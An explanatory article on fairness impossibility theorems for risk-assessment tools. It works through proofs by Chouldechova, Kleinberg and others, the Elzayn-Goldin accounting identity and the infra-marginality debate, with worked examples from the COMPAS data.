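The proofs published since 2016 all concern groups with different base rates, and they do not depend on correlations or normal distributions. A tool can meet every metric below when base rates are equal, if only by giving everyone the same score, but very few tools can meet both metrics in a pair when base rates differ.

| Metrics imposed together | Tools that meet both when base rates differ |
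|---|---|
| Predictive parity and equalized odds | Only tools with no false positives or no true positives |
| Calibration within groups and balance | Only perfect scores |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only tools whose flags are unrelated to the outcome |
| Demographic parity and sufficiency | None, not even a perfect tool |

### Predictive parity and equal error rates

Chouldechova's proof rests on one identity. In a group of n people with base rate p, the outcome occurs for pn people. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives pn(1 − FNR) true positives. The outcome does not occur for the other (1 − p)n people, so there are (1 − p)n × FPR false positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Therefore

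(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This equation follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any tool with true positives and any group in which 0 < p < 1. For Black defendants in ProPublica's data, the three factors are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, and their product is the false positive rate of 45%.

Suppose a new tool had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both Black and white defendants in Broward County. The last two factors would be the same for both groups, but the first factor, the odds of a new arrest, would be 1.06 for Black defendants, whose base rate is 51.4%, and 0.65 for white defendants, whose base rate is 39.4%. The false positive rates would therefore have to be about 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. With Barenstein's corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, they would have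 to be about 33% and 19%.

This imaginary tool satisfies three definitions of fairness from the 1970s. Both groups have the same PPV, as Linn's definition requires, and the same true positive rate, as Cole's requires. Thorndike's ratio is the true positive rate divided by the PPV, so it is also the same for both groups, at 1.08. Because the base rates differ, the groups have different false positive rates and different negative predictive values, which are 59% for Black defendants and 76% for white defendants.

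An agency could change which metric is unequal. If it required a PPV of 60% and a false positive rate of 30% for both groups, the tool would have to miss 58% of Black reoffenders and 31% of white ones. If it instead required false positive and false negative rates of 35% for both groups, flags would be correct for 66% of the Black defendants flagged and 55% of the white defendants flagged. When error rates are equal, a flag multiplies the odds of a new arrest by the same factor in both groups, so if the odds differed before the flag, they still differ after it.

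*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) works out the exact exceptions. If the error rates and PPVs are equal but the base rates are not, both sides of the identity must be zero. Either the tool never flags anyone who has the outcome, which makes it useless, or it never raises a false alarm. A tool without false alarms could flag only a tenth of the reoffenders in each group and still meet both predictive parity and equalized odds. However, its negative predictive values would differ between groups, so it would not satisfy sufficiency.

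### Calibration and balance

Chouldechova's identity applies to flags at a single threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, replacing predictive parity with calibration within groups and equal error rates with balance. The proof has four steps.

1. Calibration fixes each group's average score. If n people have a score of s, then sn of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to sn. Adding up all the scores in the group therefore gives the number of people with the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate p. In the invented group of 100 defendants, for example, 25 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.2 = 40, and 40 people had a new arrest.
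2. Let x be the average score of people with Y = 0 and y the average score of people with Y = 1. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. A group's average score is (1 − p)x + py, and by step 1 this equals p.
3. Two groups with base rates p₁ and p₂ give two equations, (1 − p₁)x + p₁y = p₁ and (1 − p₂)x + p₂y = p₂. Subtracting one from the other gives (p₁ − p₂)(y − x) = p₁ − p₂.
4. If the base rates differ, dividing by p₁ − p₂ gives y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y must be 1 and x must be 0. Everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

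If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and many values of x and y satisfy them. One solution is to give everyone a score equal to the base rate, though a judge could not use those scores to tell individuals apart.

Rearranging the equation in step 2 gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y), which closely resembles Chouldechova's identity. If a calibrated tool gave both Black and white reoffenders in Broward County an average score of 0.6, the average score among people with no new arrest would be 0.42 for Black people and 0.26 for white people.

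The proof assumes very little about how the tool works. The tool may or may not use race, and it may assign some scores at random. The conflict remains even if the tool gives the true probability of the outcome for every combination of facts. A human judge who estimated probabilities would face the same conflict. Perfect prediction would require the facts on record to determine who will be arrested again, and no court has such facts.

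One response is to require something weaker than calibration. The philosopher Benjamin Eva has advocated base rate tracking, which requires the gap between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same for every group. Calibration makes that gap zero, so every calibrated score tracks base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows with a six-person example that the reverse is not true. Two of the three Asian people and one of the three Hispanic people have the outcome. The tool gives each Asian person a score of 5/6 and each Hispanic person a score of 1/2. Both groups' average scores are 1/6 above their base rates, so the tool tracks base rates without being calibrated.

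Stewart and colleagues prove that even this weaker condition conflicts with balance, which they call equalised odds. The gap between a group's average score and its base rate is

(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(x + 1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups and p is not, the gaps can be equal only if x + 1 − y = 0, which again means that x = 0 and y = 1. The exceptions are therefore the same as before. Calibration requires accuracy as well as equal treatment, so a critic of the original theorem could have blamed the conflict on the accuracy requirement. Base rate tracking requires only that scores be equally far off in every group, so this result rules out that objection.

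The paper also claims that the exceptions stay the same if base rate tracking compares the *ratio* of the average score to the base rate. It gives no proof, and the claim is slightly too strong. Suppose a tool gives half of the reoffenders in each group a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. The ratio is 1/2 in every group and the scores are balanced, but the tool is not perfect. As with predictive parity, a tool can avoid the conflict by raising no false alarms.

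Reich and Vijaykumar described another way around these theorems in 2020, which Stewart and colleagues mention. An agency can convert a calibrated score into flags using a rule that equalises the error rates. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not apply, because only the score has to be calibrated and only the flags have to have equal error rates. But Chouldechova's identity still applies to the flags, which will have different PPVs in the two groups unless there are no false alarms.

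### Demographic parity against the other two families

Demographic parity and calibration can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, and demographic parity requires the average scores to be equal. Even a perfect tool violates demographic parity when base rates differ, because it flags exactly the people who have the outcome, and they make up a larger share of the group with the higher base rate.

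For flags, the conflict arises only if both predictive values must be equal across groups. If the tool flags a share q of a group, the group's base rate is q × PPV + (1 − q) × (1 − NPV). Two groups with the same q, PPV and NPV must therefore have the same base rate. Predictive parity alone requires only equal PPVs, so it is compatible with equal flag rates even when base rates differ. For example, a tool could flag 40% of each group in Broward County with a PPV of 70% for both. Its NPV would then be about 61% for Black defendants and 81% for white defendants.

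Equalized odds and demographic parity conflict for a different reason. The share of a group that the tool flags is

p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR = FPR + p(1 − FNR − FPR).

If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, the tool can flag the same share of each group only if 1 − FNR = FPR. It then flags people with the outcome at the same rate as people without it, so it does no better than random selection.

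*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with an invented bank that selects mortgage applications for closer study. Of the 2,000 applicants new to the workforce, 10% would repay on time, compared with 33% of the 6,000 experienced workers. Selection benefits the applicant. Each cell gives the figure for new workers first, then experienced workers.

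| Tool | Share of the group selected | Share of repayers selected | Share of non-repayers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 34%, 43% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| C | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 26%, 10% |

Tool A meets both metrics but selects people at random. Tool B has equal error rates but selects a larger share of experienced workers than of new workers. Tool C selects both groups at the same rate, but among people who would not repay, new workers are more than twice as likely to be selected as experienced workers. Official Dutch guidance on profiling uses demographic parity. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on that metric.

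The same algebra limits the popular remedy of removing all traces of the group from the data before training a model. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, cleaned data that look the same in both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome, contain no information about the outcome. Developers who want the model to predict the outcome can therefore remove only part of the group information.

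### What the proofs leave open

Chouldechova describes the unequal error rates in the COMPAS data as "a direct consequence" of predictive parity and unequal base rates. The identity implies only that some inequality was unavoidable, not the particular inequality observed. With equal PPVs and equal FNRs, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants, which is the ratio of the two groups' odds of reoffending. The actual ratio was 1.91. COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which raised the ratio by more than its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants lowered it.

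The theorems also do not determine how much inequality remains when an agency accepts small gaps in every metric. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a tool nearly meets all three of their conditions, either its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates, but how near depends on the size of the gaps.

The proofs take the recorded outcome as given. If two groups commit crimes at the same rate but are arrested at different rates, the metrics conflict when measured against arrests, though a tool that predicted crime could in principle satisfy them all. A court cannot tell from the proofs whether the groups' crime rates differ or only their arrest rates.

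The proofs also cannot settle which metric to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Miconi observes that critics can portray any imperfect predictor, human or algorithmic, as unfair by picking a suitable metric. He adds that officials should not use the conflict to excuse real discrimination. A company that blames a disparity on mathematics still has to show that its base rates are sound and that no better compromise was available.

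### The Pokémon theorem

The theorems so far concern particular pairs of metrics, but Matsui Smola and Smola prove a result about any finite list of them. Whenever the two groups' data differ, a model can pass every metric on the list and still fail another, so passing the list cannot certify that the model is fair. Unlike the earlier results, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

The proof treats a metric as a comparison of averages between groups. Demographic parity, for example, compares the average of a function that equals 1 for people the model flags and 0 for everyone else. Other metrics use other functions of the facts about a person. Suppose half the members of one group have no earlier convictions and half have two, while everyone in another group has one. The groups pass a test of equal average convictions but fail a test of equal shares of members with any conviction,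 since the share is 50% in the first group and 100% in the second.

The general argument is geometric and represents each group's data as a vector in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. The difference between the two vectors is δ. Each metric corresponds to a direction v in that space, and the disparity it measures is the dot product of v and δ. A model passes when this product is zero, meaning v is at right angles to δ. If the groups' data differ, δ is not zero, so the model fails the metric that points along δ itself. That metric measures the whole difference and is at right angles to every metric the model has passed. Similar arguments cover error rates, by comparing people with the same outcome, and calibration, by comparing facts and outcomes together.

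A finite list of comparisons can prove that two groups have identical data if the data can take only finitely many values. With d possible combinations of facts, d − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough. This is little help in practice, because 30 yes-or-no facts would require more than a billion comparisons. Matsui Smola and Smola also tested a shorter list on the COMPAS data and two sets of US income data. They matched the groups so that every input had exactly the same average in each group, but a statistical test could still tell the groups apart in all three datasets.

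How much this matters depends on what counts as unfair. The paper calls the difference that remains after a model passes every metric on the list "residual unfairness", but the theorem establishes only that the groups' data differ. Another proof in the paper shows that two groups can have the same base rates, score distributions and error rates at every threshold, with scores calibrated in both, while the facts about their members still differ. Such a difference can be harmless. Suppose one group had more spring birthdays and the score ignored birthdays. The model would treat the two groups alike by every metric in the COMPAS dispute, yet it would fail a "metric" that compared birthdays. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the decision.

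Some comparisons that a list leaves out matter. Chouldechova warns that false positive rates can be equal between groups overall but unequal among people with similar criminal records. In this invented example, nobody is rearrested, so every flag is a false positive.

| | Flagged in the first group | Flagged in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier convictions | 5 of 50 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
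| Earlier convictions | 25 of 50 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Total | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The overall rates are equal, but members of the second group are more likely to face a false alarm than members of the first with a similar record. The overall rates don't show this difference, which gives members of the second group a stronger complaint than any based on birthdays, because courts treat a person's record as relevant to risk. Chouldechova concludes that someone has to decide how finely to divide each group before comparing error rates.

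## How large the conflict is when small gaps are allowed

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an equation for how badly an imperfect score must violate calibration within groups and balance when base rates differ, which the proofs do not quantify. With suitable weights, the violations of the two metrics add up to a total that depends only on the score's accuracy and on how the groups' outcomes differ.

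### The accounting identity

The identity applies to any score that is calibrated overall, meaning that when all groups are pooled, a share s of the people with a score of s have the outcome. This is a weaker condition than calibration within groups. Let A be 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants.

The proof applies the law of total covariance twice. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. Under this law, if people are sorted into classes, the covariance of two quantities equals the average covariance within the classes plus the covariance of the class averages.

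1. Sort people by score and split Cov(Y, A). Among people with the same score, Y and A vary together only if the outcome rate differs by race. The within-class part, M, therefore measures miscalibration within groups. Because the average of Y at each score is the score itself, the other part is Cov(S, A). So Cov(Y, A) = M + Cov(S, A).
2. Sort people by outcome and split Cov(S, A). Among people with the same outcome, S and A vary together only if average scores differ by race. The within-class part, B, therefore measures imbalance. The other part is p(1 − p)(y − x)d. Here p is the base rate for everyone, y and x are the average scores of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0, and d is the Black share of people with Y = 1 minus the Black share of people with Y = 0.
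3. Cov(Y, A) is p(1 − p)d. Combining the three expressions gives M + B = p(1 − p)(1 − y + x)d.
4. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (Y − S)². Among people with score s it is s(1 − s), which is s times the share without the outcome. Averaged over everyone, that is (1 − p)x. The average score is p, so (1 − p)x = p(1 − y), and substituting this into step 3 gives

M + B = MSE × d.

B is a weighted sum of two gaps in average score, one for each outcome. The weight for an outcome is the share of all people who have it, times the Black share of those people, times the white share of those people. M is a similar sum of the gaps in outcome rate at each score. A gap therefore gets the most weight when it covers many people and both groups are well represented among them. If every gap is zero, either the MSE or d must be zero, which is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

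### The total in Broward County

In ProPublica's counts, Black people make up 66.3% of the defendants with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without one, so d is 0.116. A score with an MSE of 0.21 would have a total of 0.21 × 0.116, or about 0.024.

If that score is also calibrated within each group, M is zero and the whole total of 0.024 comes from imbalance. The weights are 0.132 for people with no new arrest and 0.104 for people with one, which add up to 0.236. Dividing the total by this sum gives 0.10. On average, Black defendants would score about 10 points out of 100 higher than white defendants with the same outcome.

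Elzayn and Goldin extend the identity to flags by treating a flag as a score with two values. For COMPAS, these values are the rates of new arrest, 0.62 among flagged people and 0.32 among everyone else. The table compares this score with others for the same people.

| Score | MSE | Total | Miscalibration (M) | Imbalance (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 for everyone | 0.249 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0 |
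| 0.51 for Black defendants, 0.39 for white | 0.245 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 |
| COMPAS flag | 0.226 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Assumed score, calibrated within groups | 0.21 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.024 |
| The same with half the error | 0.105 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |

The score in the top row is perfectly balanced, and the score in the second row is perfectly calibrated. Each violates the other metric as much as is possible at its level of accuracy. The COMPAS flag violates both metrics, and two thirds of its miscalibration comes from people with low scores.

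Halving the MSE from 0.21 to 0.105 would halve the average gap to about 5 points, but that would be hard to do. Giving everyone the same score yields an MSE of 0.249. A score with an MSE of 0.21 removes only 16% of that error, and reaching 0.105 would require removing 58%. Barenstein's corrected base rates would raise d to about 0.13, which would make the total larger for any given MSE.

### Greater accuracy and trades between metrics

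For a given population, greater accuracy reduces the total unfairness across the metrics. A change that leaves accuracy the same can only move unfairness from one metric to another, and a change that reduces accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, although improving a particular metric may still reduce accuracy.

This conclusion applies to net unfairness, because violations in opposite directions cancel. Suppose Black defendants with no new arrest scored 10 points higher than white defendants with no new arrest, while Black defendants with a new arrest scored 13 points lower than white defendants with one. With the Broward weights, B would be almost exactly zero even though both conditions fail badly, so a small total does not prove fairness. Cancellation also means that if M and B have opposite signs, a developer could reduce both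 without changing accuracy.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove an inequality that rules out such cancellation. The difference in base rates times a group's average absolute error is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the difference between the groups in how far average scores are from base rates. The second is a weighted average of the absolute gaps in average score between the groups among people with the same outcome. For a calibrated score with an MSE of 0.21 in each group, the average absolute error is 0.42. With Broward's 12-point difference in base rates, the gaps must average at least 5 points. This is about half the figure from the identity, but it holds whatever the direction of the gaps.

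Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, which cover US incomes, German credit and a Portuguese bank's marketing. They trained four kinds of model, adding input features a few at a time, and recalibrated each model overall. The measured totals closely matched the predicted ones and fell as the models became more accurate. Since the identity follows from algebra, these results mainly confirm that it still holds closely in practice, despite imperfect calibration and limited data.

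They also tried widely used methods for making models fairer. When these methods reduced one violation, they tended to increase another, and also the total, because they made the models less accurate. When they penalised a COMPAS model only for imbalance among people with a new arrest, imbalance among people with no new arrest at first moved in the opposite direction, then reversed.

### Outcomes that are not yes or no

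The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a number. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's only input is whether a person's outcome is above or below 1/2, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, so its average outcome is 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the other group. The predictions are far from perfect, yet they are calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction.

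This works because the groups differ only in how many of their members fall in each half, and the model places people in the correct half. Its errors concern a person's position within a half, which is unrelated to group. Such harmless errors are impossible with a yes-or-no outcome. For numerical outcomes, the total is the covariance between the group's share at each outcome and the model's average error at that outcome, so greater accuracy can increase the total.

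The example is contrived, and the conflict returns under two fairly natural conditions. One is that the group's share only rises, or only falls, as the outcome increases. The other is that average predictions never change faster than the outcomes. The example breaks the second condition because its predictions jump from 0.25 to 0.75 at the midpoint.

### Calibration with one equal error rate

An agency that requires calibration within groups can still equalise average scores across groups among people with one of the two outcomes. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-served group with that group's base rate. This makes the group's scores less informative but keeps them calibrated, because a random sample of a group has the same base rate as the whole group.

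Suppose a tool more accurate than COMPAS gave people with no new arrest an average score of 0.30 if they were Black and 0.20 if they were white. Replacing every white defendant's score would raise the white average to the white base rate, 0.394. To raise it to 0.30, the agency would have to replace a share of

(0.30 − 0.20) / (0.394 − 0.20) = 52%.

The average score of white reoffenders would then fall from 0.69 to 0.54, while that of Black reoffenders would stay at 0.72. Equalising scores among people with no new arrest would widen the gap between Black and white reoffenders from under 3 points to 18. The identity's total would rise from 0.016 to 0.019 because the agency would have discarded information.

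Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can achieve this equality with smaller errors unless someone finds a better score for the worse-served group. They also extend Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem to any two different measures of error.

Sometimes a calibrated tool cannot equalise even one kind of error between groups. In the earlier example of a calibrated tool that gave reoffenders of both races an average score of 0.6, people with no new arrest averaged 0.42 if they were Black and 0.26 if they were white. Replacing every white defendant's score with the white group's average would raise the 0.26 only to 0.39. Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same problem with the real COMPAS scores. On US income data they could equalise one kind of error between men and women, but the gap in the other kind grew. The method did little harm only on a heart disease dataset, where the weighted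 errors for middle-aged and older patients were already nearly equal.

They find their own method unsatisfactory, which seems right, because it helps nobody in the worse-served group and harms members of the other group at random. A white defendant whose record warrants a score of 0.1 could randomly receive 0.39. Collecting better information about the worse-served group would reduce the disparity without harming anyone in this way.

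### Tolerating gaps of a few points

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, considered seven common metrics for flags and found no usable combination of more than three under exact equality. But Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners usually accept small gaps, and that this makes the conflict much less severe.

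With Broward's base rates, a tool could have these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 29% | 24% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 45% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 60% |

No gap in the table exceeds 5 points. The false positive rates had to differ by 18 points when both groups had PPVs of exactly 60% and false negative rates of exactly 35%. The tool in the table would correctly classify 60% of Black defendants and 68% of white defendants, compared with 64% and 67% for COMPAS, so narrowing the gaps this much doesn't require much better prediction. A 5-point gap in false positive rates is still not trivial, because it means about 90 more false alarms among the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest.

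Bell and colleagues also derive a formula for tools whose false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy must be similar across groups. If each measure may differ between groups by up to γ and the base rates differ by g, a pair of false positive and false negative rates is feasible when the two rates are within 2γ/g of each other. When 2γ is at most g, the feasible share of all possible pairs is 4γ/g − 4γ²/g². For Broward's 12-point difference in base rates, this share is 97% with a tolerance of 5 points and 55% with a tolerance of 2 points. Both percentages include tools that flag people at random, so they are less encouraging than they seem.

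The researchers used a computer to count the feasible combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20. Base rates near 50% allowed more combinations than low ones. Chouldechova's identity may explain this, since it depends on the ratio of the groups' odds, which is 1.5 for base rates of 40% and 50% but 2.25 for 10% and 20%.

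They then used real data on exam results, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes, with people grouped by traits such as sex, race or place of residence. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and trait, a program searched for a set of people to select, 30% of them wrongly, such that each group's three rates were between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. It succeeded for 29 of the 32. One of the three failures was a Ukrainian language exam on which the base rates were only 4% for girls and 11% for boys.

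This is weaker evidence than it looks. The program used everyone's actual outcome to choose whom to select, so its success proves that a suitable selection exists, not that anyone could train a model to find it. The test is also lenient when few people are selected. In the diabetes data, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the disease, yet the program succeeded when it selected 5% to 10% of patients. If it selected 5%, with equal false positive rates and PPVs, it would find about 11% of the men with diabetes and 1% of the women with it. The false negative rates, 89% and 99%, would still pass because their ratio is close to 1.

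### Equal error rates from a calibrated score

An agency can also turn a calibrated score into flags with equal error rates, but applying one threshold to everyone's ordinary scores usually won't make the rates equal. In *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Camp (2025) studied scores for which the share of one group's members at a given score, divided by the other group's share, rises steadily with the score, as it does for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. At any useful threshold, the group with the higher base rate then has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

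Separate thresholds can remove the difference. In this invented example, every score is calibrated within its group.

| Evidence of risk | First group: score | People | New arrests | Second group: score | People | New arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 25 | 20 | 0.5 | 16 | 8 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 0.06 | 34 | 2 |
| Total | | 100 | 50 | | 100 | 20 |

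With a threshold of 0.45 for everyone, the false positive rate is 60% in the first group and 10% in the second, and the false negative rate is 10% in the first and 60% in the second. If the agency raises the first group's threshold to 0.6, both groups have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 60%. But the agency then flags people with a score of 0.5 in the second group and not in the first.

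The example works out exactly because the evidence is equally informative in both groups. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a blog post, points out that this is unlikely in practice. Developers would usually have to make predictions worse for one group to equalise both rates.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, keep a single threshold and change the scores instead. In the example, an agency could merge the first group's two lower categories, which contain 75 people and 30 new arrests. All 75 would get a score of 30/75 = 0.4, which is still calibrated. A threshold of 0.45 for everyone would then flag the same people as the separate thresholds did.

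This is possible only if, in every group, the PPV is at least the threshold and the rate of new arrests among unflagged people is below the threshold. Here the threshold must be above 0.4 and no higher than 0.5. More informative data make the condition easier to meet. In general, the method also moves some people between scores at random.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied this method to ProPublica's uncorrected COMPAS data, with a threshold equivalent to a 46% chance of a new arrest. They eliminated the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also used a US household survey to simulate a lender, and equalised only the approval rate among people who would pay their bills. Before the adjustment, the lender approved 79.5% of such people with more than a high school education and 66.1% of those with less. Afterwards it approved 72.7% of both groups, and its losses rose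 by about 3%. Leaving sensitive facts out of the data instead reduced the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8% and raised losses by 14%.

An agency that cares more about what a flag means can equalise the predictive values instead. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a method for this and proves that it tolerates some miscalibration. If no score is wrong by more than 3 points in either group, the gaps in predictive value cannot exceed 6 points.

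The identity still applies to all of these methods. In the invented example, the PPVs are 80% and 50% after the agency equalises the error rates. Merging the categories also raises the average score of people in the first group with no new arrest from 0.41 to 0.44, while the corresponding average in the second group stays at 0.17. The flags then have equal error rates, but the scores are less balanced than before. Both approaches also use group membership to decide whom to flag, which may be unlawful when the groups are defined by race.

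## Arguments over whether unequal error rates are unfair

An agency that equalises error rates usually has to make some scores less informative or treat people with the same risk differently. Doing so is justified only if unequal error rates are unfair or at least a sign of some other unfairness. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, describes philosophers' findings so far as broadly negative: few of the proposed metrics could be necessary for fairness, and none is sufficient. Calibration within groups still has the strongest support.

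### One threshold, two false positive rates

Suppose a court knows every defendant's exact risk of a new arrest, and flags everyone whose risk is 60%.

| | Group 1: people | Group 1: new arrests | Group 2: people | Group 2: new arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 60% (flagged) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Risk of 20% (not flagged) | 50 | 10 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 100 | 28 |

Among people with no new arrest, the court flags 20 of 60 in group 1 and 8 of 72 in group 2, so the false positive rates are 33% and 11%. The rates differ even though the court estimates everyone's risk correctly and applies the same threshold to everyone. They differ only because more people in group 1 are high-risk.

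A group's false positive rate changes with the mix of people in the group, even when the standard for flagging them stays the same. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. A double standard shows in how people close to the risk threshold are treated. If a court required a risk of 50% before flagging members of one group and 30% for the other, it would treat people with a risk of 40% differently depending on their group. The false positive rate also counts people far from the threshold, and their share can differ between groups.

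A high false positive rate can therefore mean that a group faces a lower threshold or that more of its members are high-risk. Equal rates can also hide discrimination. Suppose the court also flagged 20 of the 80 low-risk people in group 2, chosen at random. Sixteen of them would have no new arrest, which would raise group 2's false positive rate to 24/72, or 33%. The two groups' rates would match, but only because the court treated members of group 2 more harshly than members of group 1 with the same risk.

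Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated what equal false positive rates would require in Broward County, using a model that predicted new arrests for violent crime. They assumed that the right threshold was 25%, meaning that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The least harmful way to equalise the rates was then to detain white defendants above a risk of 17% and Black defendants above a risk of 31%. (The paper swaps these figures, but its discussion makes clear that white defendants would face the stricter threshold.) This would detain some white defendants whose risk was below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk was above it. Black communities would bear much of the harm from those releases, because victims of violent crime usually know their attacker.

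The claim that both groups lose depends on 25% being the right threshold for both. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm than detaining white defendants, which could justify separate thresholds.

They also reject the idea that a higher false positive rate shows that a tool has worse information about a group. Their model was slightly more accurate at ranking Black defendants than white ones, with a concordance of 76% against 75%, yet Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. When the researchers blurred the scores of Black defendants and kept the 25% threshold for everyone, the false positive rates became equal only once concordance for Black defendants had fallen to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

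A falling false positive rate does not show that a group is better off. Suppose police began arresting members of group 1 for minor drug offences, which brought in 60 more people who had no risk of the predicted outcome and whom the court released. The larger denominator would lower the group's false positive rate from 20/60 (33%) to 20/120 (17%), even though the new arrests harmed the group.

The case against equal rates is easier to accept in medicine, because patients bear most of the costs and get most of the benefits of testing. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 US adults. If doctors tested everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it. To test the same share of each group, they could raise the threshold to 2.2%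 for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. They would then miss some Asian patients who should be tested, and test some white patients whose risk is too low to justify it.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that if risk varies continuously in each group, then for almost every combination of risk distributions, a policy that makes the best decision for each person neither has equal false positive rates nor meets demographic parity. "Almost every" means that a combination drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates. By this theorem, almost no court could have complied exactly while using the best threshold for everyone. But the theorem does not determine how large the gap in error rates must be, so it is a weaker objection to a law that tolerates gaps of a few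 percentage points.

The argument also depends on treating the facts on file as given. A risk of 60% is "exact" only relative to what the court knows. Suppose a further fact divided the 50 high-risk people in group 1 into 30 with a risk of 80% and 20 with a risk of 30%. With a threshold of 1/3, the court would flag only the 30 at higher risk, of whom 6 would have no new arrest, and the false positive rate would fall from 33% to 10%. The gap in the original example is fair only if nobody could reasonably have found that fact.

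### The cost of a mistake

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long holds that fairness requires giving the risk and harm of error equal weight for each group. If a mistake does more harm to members of one group, officials should set a different threshold for that group.

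This can produce separate thresholds without equalizing error rates. The threshold is F / (F + M), which is 1/3 if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm did four times as much harm to members of group 1 as to members of group 2, perhaps because they were more likely to lose their jobs while in jail. Group 1's threshold would rise to 4/6, or 67%, and the court would flag none of its members. Its false positive rate would drop to zero, below group 2's 11%. The new gap would be as fair as the old one, because in both cases the court gave every mistake its proper weight.

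Long cares about calibration because miscalibrated scores have the same effect as setting the wrong thresholds. In the diabetes data, Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model that ignores race underestimates their risk. If doctors used that model with a nominal threshold of 1.5%, they would unknowingly apply a double standard, with an effective threshold of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients.

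### Coins in two rooms

The infra-marginality argument is easiest to illustrate with unequal base rates, but Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, constructs a case in which base rates are equal and a predictor still violates nearly every fairness metric. Each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

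In Hedden's example, 12 people in room A have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. The results below assume that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
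| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
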